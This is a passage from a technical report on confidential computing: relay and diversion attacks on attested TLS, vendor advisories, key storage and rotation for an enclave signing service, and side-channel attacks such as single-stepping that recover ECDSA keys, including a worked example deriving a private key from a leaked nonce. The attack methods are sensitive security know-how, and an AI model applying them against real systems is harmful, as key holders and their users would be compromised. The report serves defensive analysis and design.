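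Cocos AI, a platform for computing on several parties' private data, made this point in its response. In *TLS and TEEs*, Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept that the evidence is not linked to the connection's secrets, but say the protocol is secure if the private key never leaves the TEE. Their enclave also generates a new key for every connection, so an attacker has to extract it while that connection is being set up or in use, which a slow side-channel attack might not manage. The threat-intelligence firm OffSeq likewise says, in *CVE-2026-33697*, that exploiting the flaw requires physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient execution attack.

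A key can escape in easier ways. An operator might load it from outside when the enclave starts, or a bug in the enclave's program might expose it. The later version of the IETF draft by Sardar and colleagues adds weak random numbers to these risks. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. A program that relied on those values could generate a TLS key that an attacker can guess, and the evidence would still look normal.

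A security analysis can reasonably assume a stolen key, since linking evidence to a connection is partly meant to limit the damage from such a theft. But this means an attacker must successfully attack an enclave before carrying out a relay against most of the systems in the table. If the client does not require a particular machine, the stolen key can come from any genuine machine running the right program.

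The severity scores are little help in judging the risk. *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), which covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, has a published score of 7.5 out of 10, while Cocos AI's own advisory gives 7.8. The US National Vulnerability Database later classed the attack as difficult and requiring local access, and its settings give a score of about 6.3 under the standard formula.

Sardar and colleagues compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for attacks on the hardware and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is unconvincing because TEE.fail, the memory-bus attack that extracted Intel's certification key, has no score, even though it lets an attacker forge evidence without needing a relay.

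### How the makers and the IETF responded

Cocos AI acknowledged the problem in February 2026 and published its advisory in March. According to Cocos AI's *Beyond the Identity Crisis*, version 0.9.0 uses an exporter and reaches level 2, which the company calls the practical state of the art for attestation during the handshake. Sardar and his co-authors consider level 2 insufficient because the level 2 key encrypts only the client's final handshake message, while the client's data is encrypted with the level 3 key. Cocos AI is also investigating attestation after the handshake. In August it disclosed two further flaws, each scored 9.1. One was an omission that let the verifier accept evidence with an empty report data field on AMD machines.

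Privasys, another maker of confidential-computing software, acknowledged the attack in July. In September it replaced attestation during the handshake with attestation afterwards in two of its TLS libraries. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108268* (2026) describes a further case from October, a flaw in Privasys's enclave-os-virtual, which runs applications in confidential VMs. The software's attestation evidence contained the hash of the TLS key and the client's challenge but nothing from the current connection, so an attacker with the private key could relay the evidence. Privasys has fixed the flaw, which scored 9.1 for severity. Its September advisory had given what appears to be the same weakness 7.4 under an older version of the scoring system.

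Edgeless Systems, which makes Contrast, published an advisory in July, and the Confidential Computing Consortium's project archived its prototype. Sardar and colleagues wrote in September that Contrast and Meta's service remained vulnerable, and they listed no advisory from Meta. Meta's updated specification is still an improvement because a relay attack now requires a stolen TLS key. Trail of Bits had audited Meta's service without using formal methods and missed the relay attack.

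The IETF's SEAT (Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport) working group is working on this problem. Sardar says it is the first IETF group whose charter includes formal analysis. The proponents of one handshake design withdrew their draft in July. A successor draft specifies attestation both during and after the handshake, but Sardar and colleagues argue that the attestation during the handshake still lacks a shared secret and that the later attestation makes it unnecessary. Some participants have asked what security the combination adds to attestation after the handshake alone.

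Eric Rescorla, who edited the TLS 1.3 standard, objected on other grounds in *draft-fossati-seat-early-attestation and the charter*. He took no position on the draft's security but said it violates the group's charter, which forbids new TLS messages and changes to how TLS derives its keys.

Sardar co-wrote a competing draft for attestation after the handshake, so he is not a neutral judge of the alternatives. But other IETF participants have reproduced his findings about the existing designs, some with their own models.

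In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026), who works for the confidential-computing software vendor Anjuna, proposes a different order. A service would first check each enclave's evidence and send it a shared secret, which the enclaves would then use to set up connections. A machine without the secret could not join. This design avoids the timing problem in TLS, but it still depends on the enclave keeping a private key safe. The service has to encrypt the secret for a key named in the evidence, so an attacker who has stolen the matching private key can read the secret too.

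### Reaching the right enclave

A client must check that its connection ends inside the attested enclave and that this enclave is the one it meant to reach. A relay attack makes the client wrongly believe that the connection ends inside the attested enclave. A diversion attack connects the client to a genuine enclave that runs the expected program but is not the one the client meant to reach.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) traces diversion to how two designs, Intel's RA-TLS and an IETF draft called TLS-a, authenticate the server. Both send evidence in place of the ordinary certificate and sign the handshake with a key that the enclave generated. Without the ordinary certificate, the hospital can't tell whose server it has reached. It accepts any enclave with the right measurement, so an attacker on the network can send it to a different machine.

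Sometimes this makes no difference, because two identical copies of Medsign on equally secure machines should treat a scan the same way. It matters if the attacker owns the other machine and can break into it physically, or if the hospital has promised to keep scans in one country. Even a level 3 link does not help, because the hospital's connection and the evidence both belong to the same enclave.

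The ordinary certificate alone is not enough either, because even if it names the right company, that company could hold the private key on an unprotected server. The hospital needs a certificate for the server's long-term identity and evidence about the enclave, both tied to the same connection. It could also accept only particular chips, but SEAT participants have asked how a client would know which chip identifiers are legitimate.

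Relay and diversion need separate fixes. Sardar and his co-authors began their relay analysis with a model that already ruled out diversion, and the relay attacks still worked.

### An attested API router

AI agents often reach models through an API router, a service that handles accounts with several model providers. The agent's TLS connection ends at the router, which opens another to the provider, so the router can read everything the agent and provider send each other. A malicious router could steal passwords from a prompt or replace a harmless command in the model's reply with one that installs malware on the user's computer.

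*The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a router from June 2026 that handles this traffic inside an AWS Nitro enclave. The trusted code is 851 lines long. Accounts and billing stay outside the enclave. Each connection starts as follows:

1. A small program on the user's computer sends the enclave a fresh challenge.
2. The enclave returns evidence containing the challenge and a hash of the certificate for its TLS connection.
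3. The program checks the evidence, the debug setting and the measurement. It also checks that the certificate hash matches the connection it is using.
4. Only then does it send the prompt and the user's credential over that connection.

The relay in the earlier table fails at step 3 because its own certificate has a different hash. AEGIS also avoids a common mistake by sending nothing sensitive until the checks succeed. Passing traffic through the enclave adds about six milliseconds per request.

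In Sardar's terms, AEGIS links its evidence to a key and a challenge, but not to a secret from the connection. A relay with a stolen TLS private key could present the same certificate and would probably pass the checks. The AEGIS threat model excludes this case by assuming sound hardware and leaving side channels out of scope. Adding a TLS exporter value to the evidence would be sensible.

The protection also does not cover the provider. AEGIS checks the provider's ordinary certificate and passes the provider's reply on unchanged, but it receives no evidence of which model produced the reply.

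### Signed outputs and secrets

A relay cannot alter Medsign's statement without invalidating the signature, so a signed output does not need a secure route. But suppose the relay's operator has stolen Medsign's TLS key, though not its signing key *sk*. The operator can decrypt the hospital's scan, send it to Medsign with the hospital's random value, and return the signed reading. The signature is valid and the reading is genuine, but the operator now has a copy of the patient's scan.

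Linking evidence to the connection therefore matters most for secrets sent to an enclave, such as scans, prompts, passwords and private model weights. It also matters for replies that a client acts on before a signature arrives. An AI agent may run the first command in a streamed reply while the rest is still arriving, and a signature over the complete reply would come too late to stop it.

Some relays do threaten signed outputs. A verifier who does not check that the evidence covers *pk* might trust a substituted key, and a certificate authority can make a similar mistake. Reddy (2026) warns that checking evidence separately from the private key used in a certificate request can allow key substitution or relay attacks. The authority might then certify the company's own key based on Medsign's evidence, and everyone who trusts the certificate would accept the company's signatures.

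If an attacker steals *sk*, even a level 3 link between evidence and connection does not protect signed outputs. An insurer who receives a reading months later never had a connection to Medsign and can check only the signature. Evidence tied to the hospital's connection also helps the insurer little, because the insurer cannot independently confirm a value derived from that connection's keys. A service that receives secrets and signs outputs should therefore produce two kinds of evidence, one for *pk* that anyone can check later and one for each client's connection.

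A different relay attack can deceive an auditor who wants to know what a particular server is running. The company can forward the auditor's challenge to a compliant machine elsewhere and return that machine's evidence and signed statements. No key has to leak, and every statement is true of the machine that signed it. The auditor wrongly concludes that the statements describe the server they are auditing, and preventing this error requires proof of the signing machine's identity or location.

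## Storing, sharing and replacing the signing key

Medsign's private key *sk* is in protected memory, whose contents are lost when the enclave stops. Servers restart after firmware updates, crashes and power cuts, so the company has to decide beforehand how Medsign will get a key after a restart. Medsign can generate a new key at each start, encrypt the old one and keep it on disk, fetch it from a separate service, or accept one from the company.

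The hospital's checks give the same result in all four cases, because the report data field contains a hash of *pk* regardless of where *sk* came from. The cases differ in who else could have a copy of *sk*, which the hospital can find out only from Medsign's source code and, for some designs, from evidence about other machines.

| Choice | Who could hold a copy of *sk* | What the evidence supports, given an audit of the code | How it fails |
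|---|---|---|---|
| New key at each start | Nobody outside the running enclave | Only this enclave, since its last start, can sign | Recipients have to accept a new *pk* after every restart |
| Sealed key | Other enclaves on the same chip that can derive the sealing key | This program, or this publisher's programs, signed on this chip | The host restores old data, or the chip dies and takes the key with it |
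| Key from a broker | The broker, its administrators and every enclave the broker approves | This enclave has the key, and the broker's rules determine who else does | Somebody changes the rules |
| Imported key | The company | This enclave can use the key | The company signs on another computer |

### A new key at each start

If a service loses its signing key, anyone can still check old signatures with the old public key, and the service only needs recipients to accept a new one. Losing an encryption key does much more harm because the service also loses the data it encrypted with that key. Most published designs for keeping keys across restarts are about encryption keys, and their reasons for making backups are weaker for signing keys.

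If Medsign generates a new key at each start, *sk* never has to leave the enclave, but recipients must check new evidence after each restart. The exchange itself is quick. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) measured about 188 milliseconds for attestation from start to finish on an AMD confidential VM. Recipients who cannot check evidence at all, such as an insurer whose software has one public key built in, need a certificate authority or some other intermediary to accept each new key for them.

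A new key at each start also makes it easier to stop the company from requesting several readings of one scan and forwarding the one it prefers. Medsign can keep in memory, next to *sk*, its record of the random values *r* it has already answered. Restarting the enclave wipes both the record and the key, and a second copy of Medsign has a different key. The hospital therefore only has to choose a *pk* before it sends *r* and reject any reading whose signature doesn't verify with that *pk*.

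### Sealing

Sealing means encrypting data under a key that only the same enclave, or enclaves from the same publisher, can derive on the same chip. If Medsign ran in an SGX enclave, it would request a sealing key from the processor, encrypt *sk* with it and give the result to the host to store. After a restart, it would get the same sealing key from the processor and decrypt *sk*. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs programs in SGX enclaves, seals the enclave's signing key this way. According to its *Sealing*, it does so because the enclave creates that key during remote attestation.

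The developer must choose which enclaves can derive the sealing key. Intel (2016) describes two options. Sealing to the program uses the enclave's measurement, so only an identical build on the same chip can read the data, and even a one-line bug fix prevents the new version from reading it. Sealing to the publisher uses the identity of whoever signed the enclave's code. Later versions can read the data, and so can the publisher's other programs if they have the same product number and an equal or higher security version.

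Sealing to the publisher makes upgrades easier, but it endangers *sk* if the company publishes Medsign itself, because the company could write a second enclave that unseals and prints *sk* without changing the audited program. The simplest sealing function in Intel's software kit uses the publisher's identity by default, so a developer who doesn't consider the choice gets the weaker option. An auditor can see in the source code which option the program uses.

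AMD's confidential VMs can similarly request a key derived from a root key and use it for sealing, according to the Linux kernel's *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. In Singh's kernel code, the request has fields for the VM's security version, the platform's TCB version and a selection of the VM's properties to mix into the key. If the selection omits the VM's measurement, different software on the same chip could obtain the same key.

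Under either vendor's scheme, data sealed on one chip is unreadable on another, so if a cloud provider moves a workload to a new server, the workload cannot unseal *sk* there. An attacker could also steal the sealing key and decrypt every *sk* sealed under it.

### Rollback and clones

A sealed file contains an authentication tag that reveals any alteration but not the file's age. *Securing Filesystems for Confidential Computing* (2026) describes the resulting attack, called rollback, in which the host copies the whole disk and later restores the old copy. The old data and tags still match, so the enclave accepts them.

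A host that rolls back Medsign's disk can restore an old record of used *r* values and request a second reading of the same scan. It can also restore a signing key that the company said it had retired, because Medsign can delete the sealed file but not a copy the host made earlier.

The usual defence is a counter that can only go up. Medsign seals its state together with the counter's value and compares the two when it starts. *Chimera* (2026) sets out an unpleasant choice about the order of the steps. Suppose the counter is at 41:

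- If Medsign raises the counter to 42 and the power fails before it writes the new state, the disk still holds state 41. After the restart, this looks exactly like a rollback. Medsign has to refuse the state, and it may never recover.
- If Medsign writes state 42 first, the host can stop it before it raises the counter, restart it and get it to write a different state 42. Both match the counter later, and Medsign cannot tell which is newer.

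A signing service should raise the counter first, because at worst it will have to generate a new key. A database might instead accept some risk of rollback to avoid losing its contents.

Finding a trustworthy counter is harder. Sommer and colleagues cite SGX hardware counters that took 60 to 250 milliseconds per update and wore out within days, and confidential VMs have no hardware counters. Sommer and colleagues' system keeps the counter in an outside service and groups updates into batches. A crash then loses at most the last one or two batches, depending on the settings. The hospital also has to trust that service.

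A counter may not stop cloning, in which the host runs two copies of an enclave at once. Intel acknowledges that SGX cannot distinguish two enclaves running the same program on the same machine. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 SGX designs and found 14 vulnerable to cloning, including three that used counters against rollback.

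In one attack, the host can defeat a counter by starting two copies of an enclave and pausing the first just after it raises the counter. After the second copy raises it too, both read the same value and seal different states under it. The enclave will later accept either state.

If Medsign sealed *sk*, two copies of Medsign could unseal it and keep separate records of used *r* values. The company would then get two valid readings for one request, both under the *pk* that the hospital chose. The counter service in Sommer and colleagues' design rejects cloned copies. Briongos and colleagues built a detector that lets an enclave detect another copy of itself when the two compete for the processor's cache. It was highly accurate in their tests and added about 800 lines to the trusted code.

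### Key brokers

A key broker is a service that releases a secret to an enclave only after checking its evidence. It lets a key outlive any one chip and lets several servers share it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, gives a reference design in which the secret is the key that decrypts a model's weights. The *KBS Attestation Protocol*, from the open-source Confidential Containers project, follows the same pattern of request, challenge, attestation and response. With *sk* as the secret, the exchange would run as follows:

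1. Medsign starts and generates a temporary key pair for encryption.
2. It asks the broker for *sk*, and the broker replies with a fresh challenge.
3. Medsign requests evidence with a hash of the temporary public key and the challenge in the report data field, and sends it to the broker with the temporary public key.
4. The broker checks the evidence, compares the measurement with its list of approved values and consults its release policy.
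5. If everything passes, the broker encrypts *sk* with the temporary public key and sends it.
6. Medsign decrypts *sk*, discards the temporary key pair and begins signing.

The host relays all these messages but cannot read *sk*. Medsign then sends evidence containing a hash of *pk* to the hospital, as usual. That evidence contains nothing about the broker, which also has *sk* and may have given it to other machines.

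The hospital therefore has to trust the broker's software, its policy and everyone who can change the policy. In Trustee, the Confidential Containers project's broker, changes to several parts could affect who receives the key. NVIDIA's *Attestation* describes one service that answers requests, one that verifies evidence and one that stores the approved measurements. By default, Trustee refuses any client without valid evidence from a TEE. This default is a policy, and an administrator with the right credentials can replace it. An administrator who can add an approved measurement can make Trustee accept different software without changing the policy.

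Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example with a cloud provider's own key service. An attacker takes over the model owner's administrator account on AWS, finds the encrypted weights and the key that protects them, edits the policy to grant himself access, and decrypts the weights. He never attacks an enclave. They discuss three places to put the broker:

| Location | Advantage | Weakness for weights | Weakness for *sk*, if the AI company is the suspect |
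|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service | Built-in support for checking enclaves | Open to the provider and to anyone who takes over the account | The company administers the account |
| The model owner's own machine | The cloud provider cannot edit the policy | The owner has to build a secure broker and expose it to a network | The company has *sk* outright |
| Inside the inference enclave | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build without persistent storage | None from the location itself |

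The last two columns differ because the two kinds of key protect different parties. The model owner wants to keep its weights from the cloud provider, so it can safely run the broker itself. The hospital wants assurance that the company cannot sign outside Medsign, which a broker under the company's control cannot give. A signing service can copy the message exchange from the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, but the broker should belong to someone other than the company, such as the testing laboratory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise logging every release and keeping the broker offline when nobody needs it. This suits Medsign, which needs *sk* only when it starts, so a release at any other time would be a warning sign.

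A broker can also run in its own enclave and give the hospital evidence about its code, but it then faces the restart problem itself. One way around this is to run several copies. *Dstack* (Zhou, Wang and Yin, 2025) describes a broker in which the first machine generates a root key and gives it to other machines after checking their evidence, so the key survives as long as one machine is running. The broker derives each application's keys from the root key, including an ECDSA signing key, so an attacker who breaks into any one of these machines can compute the signing keys of every application the broker serves.

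A broker's rules can also be too coarse. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system in which one confidential VM hosts many containers, which are separately packaged programs. The launch measurement covers the VM but not the containers that start later, so a broker that checks only the measurement would give one container's secret to any other. If Medsign were one of those containers, another container could fetch *sk*. Confidential AI had to create a separate identity for each workload to prevent such access.

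Where the key is generated makes little difference. At All Systems Go! (2026), a Linux conference, Matias Vara Larsen of Red Hat presented a design in which a VM generates its disk encryption key at first boot, stores it with a broker and retrieves it at later boots. If a signing key were stored this way, an auditor could truthfully say that an enclave generated it, but the broker would still have a copy.

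### Imported keys

The company could also generate *sk* on an ordinary computer and load it into Medsign. Sommer and colleagues' storage system works this way: the user encrypts a storage key so that only the attested VM can read it. This makes sense for their system because the user is protecting their own data from the cloud provider and has no reason to leak the key.

Loading a key generated outside Medsign is close to useless for signed readings. If the company generates *sk* on a laptop and then loads it into Medsign, the hospital's seven checks all pass, but the laptop can still sign "no fracture" under the same *pk*.

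Importing an existing key is reasonable when its owner is trusted. For example, a publisher that signs weights files may want to move its established key into an enclave to protect it from theft. The publisher must load the key after launch, over an encrypted channel to an attested enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn against putting secrets in the enclave image, because anyone who obtains the image can extract them.

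### Who approves an upgrade

Suppose the company fixes a bug and releases Medsign 2, which has a new measurement. If Medsign generates a new key at each start, the hospital sees the new measurement beside the new *pk* and can decide whether to accept them. If the old *sk* carries over, someone else has already decided that Medsign 2 may sign under a key the hospital trusts.

For a sealed key, the publisher may decide which new version of the enclave can receive it. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) treats an upgrade as a special case of moving an enclave between devices. A move requires both enclaves to have the same measurement, but an upgrade changes the measurement, so the protocol instead checks that both enclaves have the same publisher's public key. With a broker, whoever can add a measurement to the approved list decides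 which version receives the key.

A malicious approval hands *sk* to hostile code without breaking any hardware:

1. The company builds Medsign 2.1, which is Medsign 2 with a command that prints *sk*.
2. It adds the measurement of Medsign 2.1 to the broker's approved list.
3. It starts Medsign 2.1 on a genuine, fully patched server. The broker finds an approved measurement and releases *sk*.
4. The company copies *sk*, shuts down Medsign 2.1 and removes the measurement from the list.
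5. It goes back to running Medsign 2. The hospital's next challenge brings back correct evidence for the audited program and the same *pk*.

All this could take a few minutes. The company can then sign readings on any computer and put last year's date on them.

Splitting the power to approve new versions makes this harder. In Zhou and colleagues' system, developers submit a hash of the new version to a contract on a blockchain. Designated people, such as developers, auditors and community representatives, must sign before the contract approves the version, and the chain permanently records each signature. The broker releases secrets only to versions the contract has approved. A company that controlled enough of the signatures could still approve Medsign 2.1, but it could not hide the approval.

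The signers also have to audit each new version and rebuild it from source before they approve its hash. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of whether outsiders can rebuild TEE software, notes that this work is beyond most end users. The hospital will have to delegate the job, and the testing laboratory is the obvious choice if every upgrade needs its signature.

Somebody also has to withdraw old approvals. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attacks, in which an attacker starts a retired version with a known flaw, lets the broker release the key to it, and uses the flaw to extract the key. If Medsign 1 has such a flaw and its measurement stays on the list, releasing Medsign 2 does not protect *sk*. Sealing to a publisher has the same weakness if the developer forgets to raise the security version, because the old program can then unseal the new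 program's data.

### One key or five hundred

Suppose the company runs Medsign on 500 servers, each of which signs 2,000 readings a day. If the servers share one key, all one million daily readings verify under the same *pk*, and an attacker who extracts *sk* from any server can forge readings for the whole service. If each server has its own key, the same break-in casts doubt on only that server's 2,000 daily readings.

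Suppose each server has a 0.1 per cent chance of a break-in over a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

Separate keys leave this figure unchanged but reduce how much of the service is exposed. With a shared key, there is a 39 per cent chance that the company's whole service is open to forgery. With separate keys, the expected number of exposed servers is 0.5, or 0.1 per cent of the service.

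In practice, server break-ins are rarely independent. If a firmware flaw affects all 500 servers, an attacker with enough time can collect all 500 keys. An attacker who has stolen the chip vendor's certification key can forge evidence for their own keys. A dishonest company can also choose to attack its own worst-patched server.

Even with separate keys, the thief can use the one stolen key to sign any reading, including one for a scan that another server handled. A hospital that accepts all 500 keys equally would accept that reading as genuine. The hospital gets the full benefit of separate keys only if it chooses a *pk* before sending each scan and records the choice.

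Shared keys are nevertheless common. *The Forking Way* (2024) reports that three blockchains, Secret Network, Phala and Ten, each rely on a global secret that all their enclaves hold. Sharing lets a user encrypt a request once and send it to any machine, and the secret survives even if most of the machines are lost. *Ekiden* (2018), a design for private blockchain programs, notes that each extra copy guards against loss but gives attackers another target. A signing service gains little from sharing its key because it can tolerate losing one.

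In the AI company Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted service, customers send prompts to models in confidential VMs. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, each VM generates its own encryption key pair at startup, puts the public key in the attestation evidence, and always keeps the private key in protected memory. The customer's software trusts any VM that passes one common policy, so Cohere can add servers without copying a key between them.

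Most of this design would still work with a signing key in place of the encryption key, but the evidence would have to last longer. On Intel machines, Cohere's customers rely on attestation tokens that expire after a few minutes, which is long enough for someone about to send a prompt. An insurer who checks a signed reading a year later would need the *pk*, the evidence and the vendor's certificates from the day it was signed, so the service would have to archive them.

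Cohere also writes the code and publishes the approved measurements as signed releases in a public log. Customers can see each change and rebuild the open-source code to check it, but Cohere does not mention needing anyone else's consent to make one. Because each VM generates its own key, a hostile release could not obtain keys from earlier VMs. However, it could generate new keys that customers' software would accept until somebody noticed the release.

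### Routine rotation and expiry

Replacing a signing key on a schedule limits how many signatures one theft can put in doubt. An enclave can do it without stopping:

1. It generates a second key pair and requests evidence for the new public key.
2. It publishes the new key and evidence while it continues to sign with the old key.
3. It switches to the new key and erases the old private key.
4. The service keeps the old public key and its evidence so that people can check old signatures.

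Encryption keys need a longer changeover than signing keys. When Zhou and colleagues' broker replaces its root key, both the old and the new key stay valid for a time so that applications can re-encrypt their data. Signatures don't need to be converted, so the old private key can be deleted as soon as recipients have the new public key.

Rotation is only worth doing if no copy of the old private key remains. An enclave that never exported the key can erase it from memory. With a sealed key, the host may have kept the encrypted file, which the same program can open again. A broker that holds the key has to delete its copy as well, and if the company imported the key, nobody can check whether it kept a copy.

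An expiry date alone doesn't prevent backdating, because the signer writes the date on the reading. A thief who steals an expired key in March can sign a reading and date it to January. The recipient therefore needs a date from somebody else, such as an entry in a public log made when Medsign signed the reading. With daily keys and logged readings, a key stolen in March can't be used to fake a reading from January.

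### Threshold signing

In threshold signing, several servers each hold only a share of *sk*, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to make a signature. A simple way to split the key is to make it the value of a straight line at zero. If *sk* = 7 and the line is *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, servers 1, 2 and 3 get the shares *f*(1) = 10, *f*(2) = 13 and *f*(3) = 16. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore *f*(0) = 7, but a line through just one of them can have any value at zero. Real systems use very large numbers and modular arithmetic, and the servers compute the signature from their shares without reconstructing *sk*.

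The servers can also refresh their shares without changing *sk* or *pk*, so recipients notice nothing. They add a second line that passes through the origin, say *g*(*x*) = 5*x*, and the shares become 15, 23 and 31. The new line is 7 + 8*x*, which still gives 7 at zero. An attacker who stole the share 10 from server 1 last month and steals 23 from server 2 today gets a line that gives −3 at zero instead of 7. To learn *sk*, the attacker has to break into two servers between one refresh and the next.

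*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) spreads the shares over different kinds of TEE so that one hardware flaw does not expose enough of them to sign. The prototype runs on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and CSV, a TEE from the Chinese chip maker Hygon. A committee of 3*t* + 1 machines can tolerate *t* corrupt ones, and signing takes *t* + 1 shares, so with 61 machines an attacker would need 21 shares. When a vendor withdraws a machine's certification, the committee votes to remove the machine and then refreshes the shares. Xu and colleagues regard administrators' credentials as a single point of attack, so no administrator can change the membership alone.

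They assume that each kind of TEE needs its own exploit. This assumption is weak for SGX and TDX, which share an Intel certification key, so an attacker who stole one key could present a fake machine of either type and ask to join. The messaging service Signal uses a better mix for recovering users' keys, storing shares on Intel SGX, AMD SEV and AWS Nitro at different cloud providers.

If the servers are signing a reading and only one of them has run the model, the others must either run it again or rely on that server's evidence before they add their shares. Running an X-ray model 21 times for each scan would take a lot of computing power, and relying on one server's evidence loses much of the protection that the threshold was meant to add. Threshold signing is better suited to rare, important signatures, such as a publisher's signature on a weights file or the approval of a new measurement.

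## Side channels that leak the signing key from a running enclave

Medsign has to use *sk* to sign, however carefully it stores the key, and the company that runs the server can watch the machine during signing. The company can time the enclave's operations, see which memory pages the program accesses, and measure the enclave's effects on parts of the processor it shares with other software. Any of these effects that depends on a secret is a side channel.

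Signing is an easy target for several reasons. The host decides when the enclave runs, can interrupt it at any moment, and manages the page tables, which map a program's addresses to physical memory. It can submit as many scans as it likes, and Medsign signs every reading with the same private key. The company has Medsign's code, so it knows which instructions handle the key.

Chip vendors leave most of this problem to software developers. AMD's *SNPeek* (2026) responds to a toolkit that measures leaks from confidential VMs. It classes every technique in the toolkit as known, documented and outside the SEV-SNP threat model. But a researcher behind one attack on AMD's chips told SecurityWeek that attacks from an untrusted hypervisor are exactly what these technologies are supposed to prevent.

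### How a nonce reveals the private key

Many programs sign with ECDSA, an algorithm based on elliptic curves. For each signature, the signer picks a secret random number *k*, called the nonce, and uses it only once. It multiplies a fixed point on the curve by *k* and takes the result's horizontal coordinate as *r*. It then computes:

s = k⁻¹(h + r d) mod n

Here *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the private key (*sk* in the earlier examples) and *n* is a public parameter of the curve. The inverse k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by *k*, modulo *n*. The signature consists of *r* and *s*.

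A recipient knows everything in the equation except *k* and *d*. Anyone who also learns *k* can rearrange it to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(s k − h) mod n

Take n = 101, d = 37, k = 12, r = 50 and h = 20. The value of *r* is set by hand here, whereas a real signer would calculate it from the curve. The signer computes:

- h + r d = 20 + 50 × 37 = 1,870, which is 52 modulo 101.
- k⁻¹ = 59, because 12 × 59 = 708 = 7 × 101 + 1.
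- s = 59 × 52 = 3,068, which is 38 modulo 101.

An attacker who learns that *k* was 12 then computes:

- s k − h = 38 × 12 − 20 = 436, which is 32 modulo 101.
- r⁻¹ = 99, because 50 × 99 = 4,950 = 49 × 101 + 1.
- d = 99 × 32 = 3,168, which is 37 modulo 101.

Real keys are usually 256 bits long, but the calculation is the same and takes almost no time. One leaked nonce is enough.

### When only a few bits leak

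An attacker can also recover the key from a few bits of each of many nonces. In the example, the signature (50, 38) implies that *k* = 59 − 4*d* modulo 101. If a side channel reveals that the top three of the nonce's seven bits are zero, then *k* is between 1 and 15, and only 15 of the 100 possible private keys fit.

Another signature with a similarly short nonce gives a new equation for the same *d*. Each of the 14 wrong candidates has about a 15 per cent chance of also fitting the new equation. After four such signatures, 37 is usually the only candidate left.

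A 256-bit key has too many candidates to test one by one, so attackers use lattice reduction, which turns the equations into a search for an unusually short vector in a regular grid of points. As a rough guide, the total number of leaked bits must exceed the key's length.

In *TPM-FAIL* (2019), Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues used this method against trusted platform modules. The modules signed slightly faster when the nonce began with zeros. The researchers recovered a 256-bit key from an Intel firmware module in less than two minutes, using about 1,300 timed signatures. They needed fewer than 40,000 for a separate STMicroelectronics chip, which had been certified under requirements that included resistance to timing attacks. They also recovered a VPN server's key over a local network by timing 45,000 connections. Intel issued a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics supplied a new chip version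 that resisted the attack.

### Single-stepping

A hostile host can get a much finer measurement than the time taken by a whole signature. In single-stepping, it sets a timer to interrupt the enclave just after it resumes, so that the enclave completes only one instruction at a time. The host can also mark a page of memory as absent, which makes the processor report the enclave's next access to that page. With both techniques, the host can find the start of the signing routine and count the instructions between two known points. If some nonces cause an extra loop iteration, the count is higher for those nonces.

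Intel built a defence against single-stepping into the TDX module. When an interrupt arrives, the module checks how long the VM has run and how far it has moved through its code. If the pattern looks like single-stepping, the module executes a random number of further instructions before it returns control to the host.

Wilke, Sieck and Eisenbarth (2024), in *TDXdown*, got round this defence in two ways. They manipulated the module's measurement of elapsed time so that a single instruction seemed to take a normal amount of time and the defence never started. They also found that the defence itself leaked information, because the module entered the VM separately for each extra instruction and left traces in the processor's cache that the host could count. They named this second method StumbleStepping.

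The attack targeted how two cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and wolfSSL, generated nonces. Both libraries took a long random number, divided it by *n* and kept the remainder. The division routine estimates part of the answer and corrects the estimate if it is too high. The number of corrections reveals the top bits of some nonces.

| | OpenSSL, by single-stepping | wolfSSL, by StumbleStepping |
|---|---|---|
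| Curve | brainpoolP224r1 | secp160r1 |
| Bits learned from a useful signature | 7 | 15 |
| Useful signatures needed | 33 | 12 |
| Signatures observed to find them | 170,000 | 700,000 |
| Time to collect them | 94 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Time to compute the key | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |

The figures fit the rough guide, since 33 × 7 is 231 bits for a 224-bit curve and 12 × 15 is 180 bits for a 160-bit curve.

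Both curves are uncommon. Attempts on two longer curves failed because too few bits leaked, and the analysis did not cover P-256, which is far more widely used. The researchers also made the attack easier by writing the program that requested the signatures and having it report the library's memory address.

Intel rated the problem reported in *TDXDown* (2024) as low severity and updated the detection method in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module. It declared StumbleStepping out of scope and pointed out that the libraries' flaws did not depend on TDX. However, earlier researchers had found the wolfSSL leak and judged it too small to exploit, and the host's control over a TDX machine made it exploitable. wolfSSL fixed its code in version 5.6.6, and OpenSSL acknowledged the leak and began work on a fix.

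Intel's update stopped the known single-stepping attacks until *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could predict the defence's random choices. The attacker runs a second confidential VM on the same machine and uses it to work out the defence's internal state. Single-stepping then succeeded more than 99.99 per cent of the time, a higher rate than on a machine with no defence. The researchers used it to attack ECDSA in OpenSSL.

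TDXploit takes 3.7 milliseconds per step, or almost four seconds for a thousand instructions. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) notes that a program could easily detect this delay with a time limit. Intel (2025) again rated the flaw low severity, described it as a predictable seed in a random number generator, and fixed it in versions 1.5.16 and 2.0.8 of the module. A verifier can require these versions through the TCB check.

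### Caches

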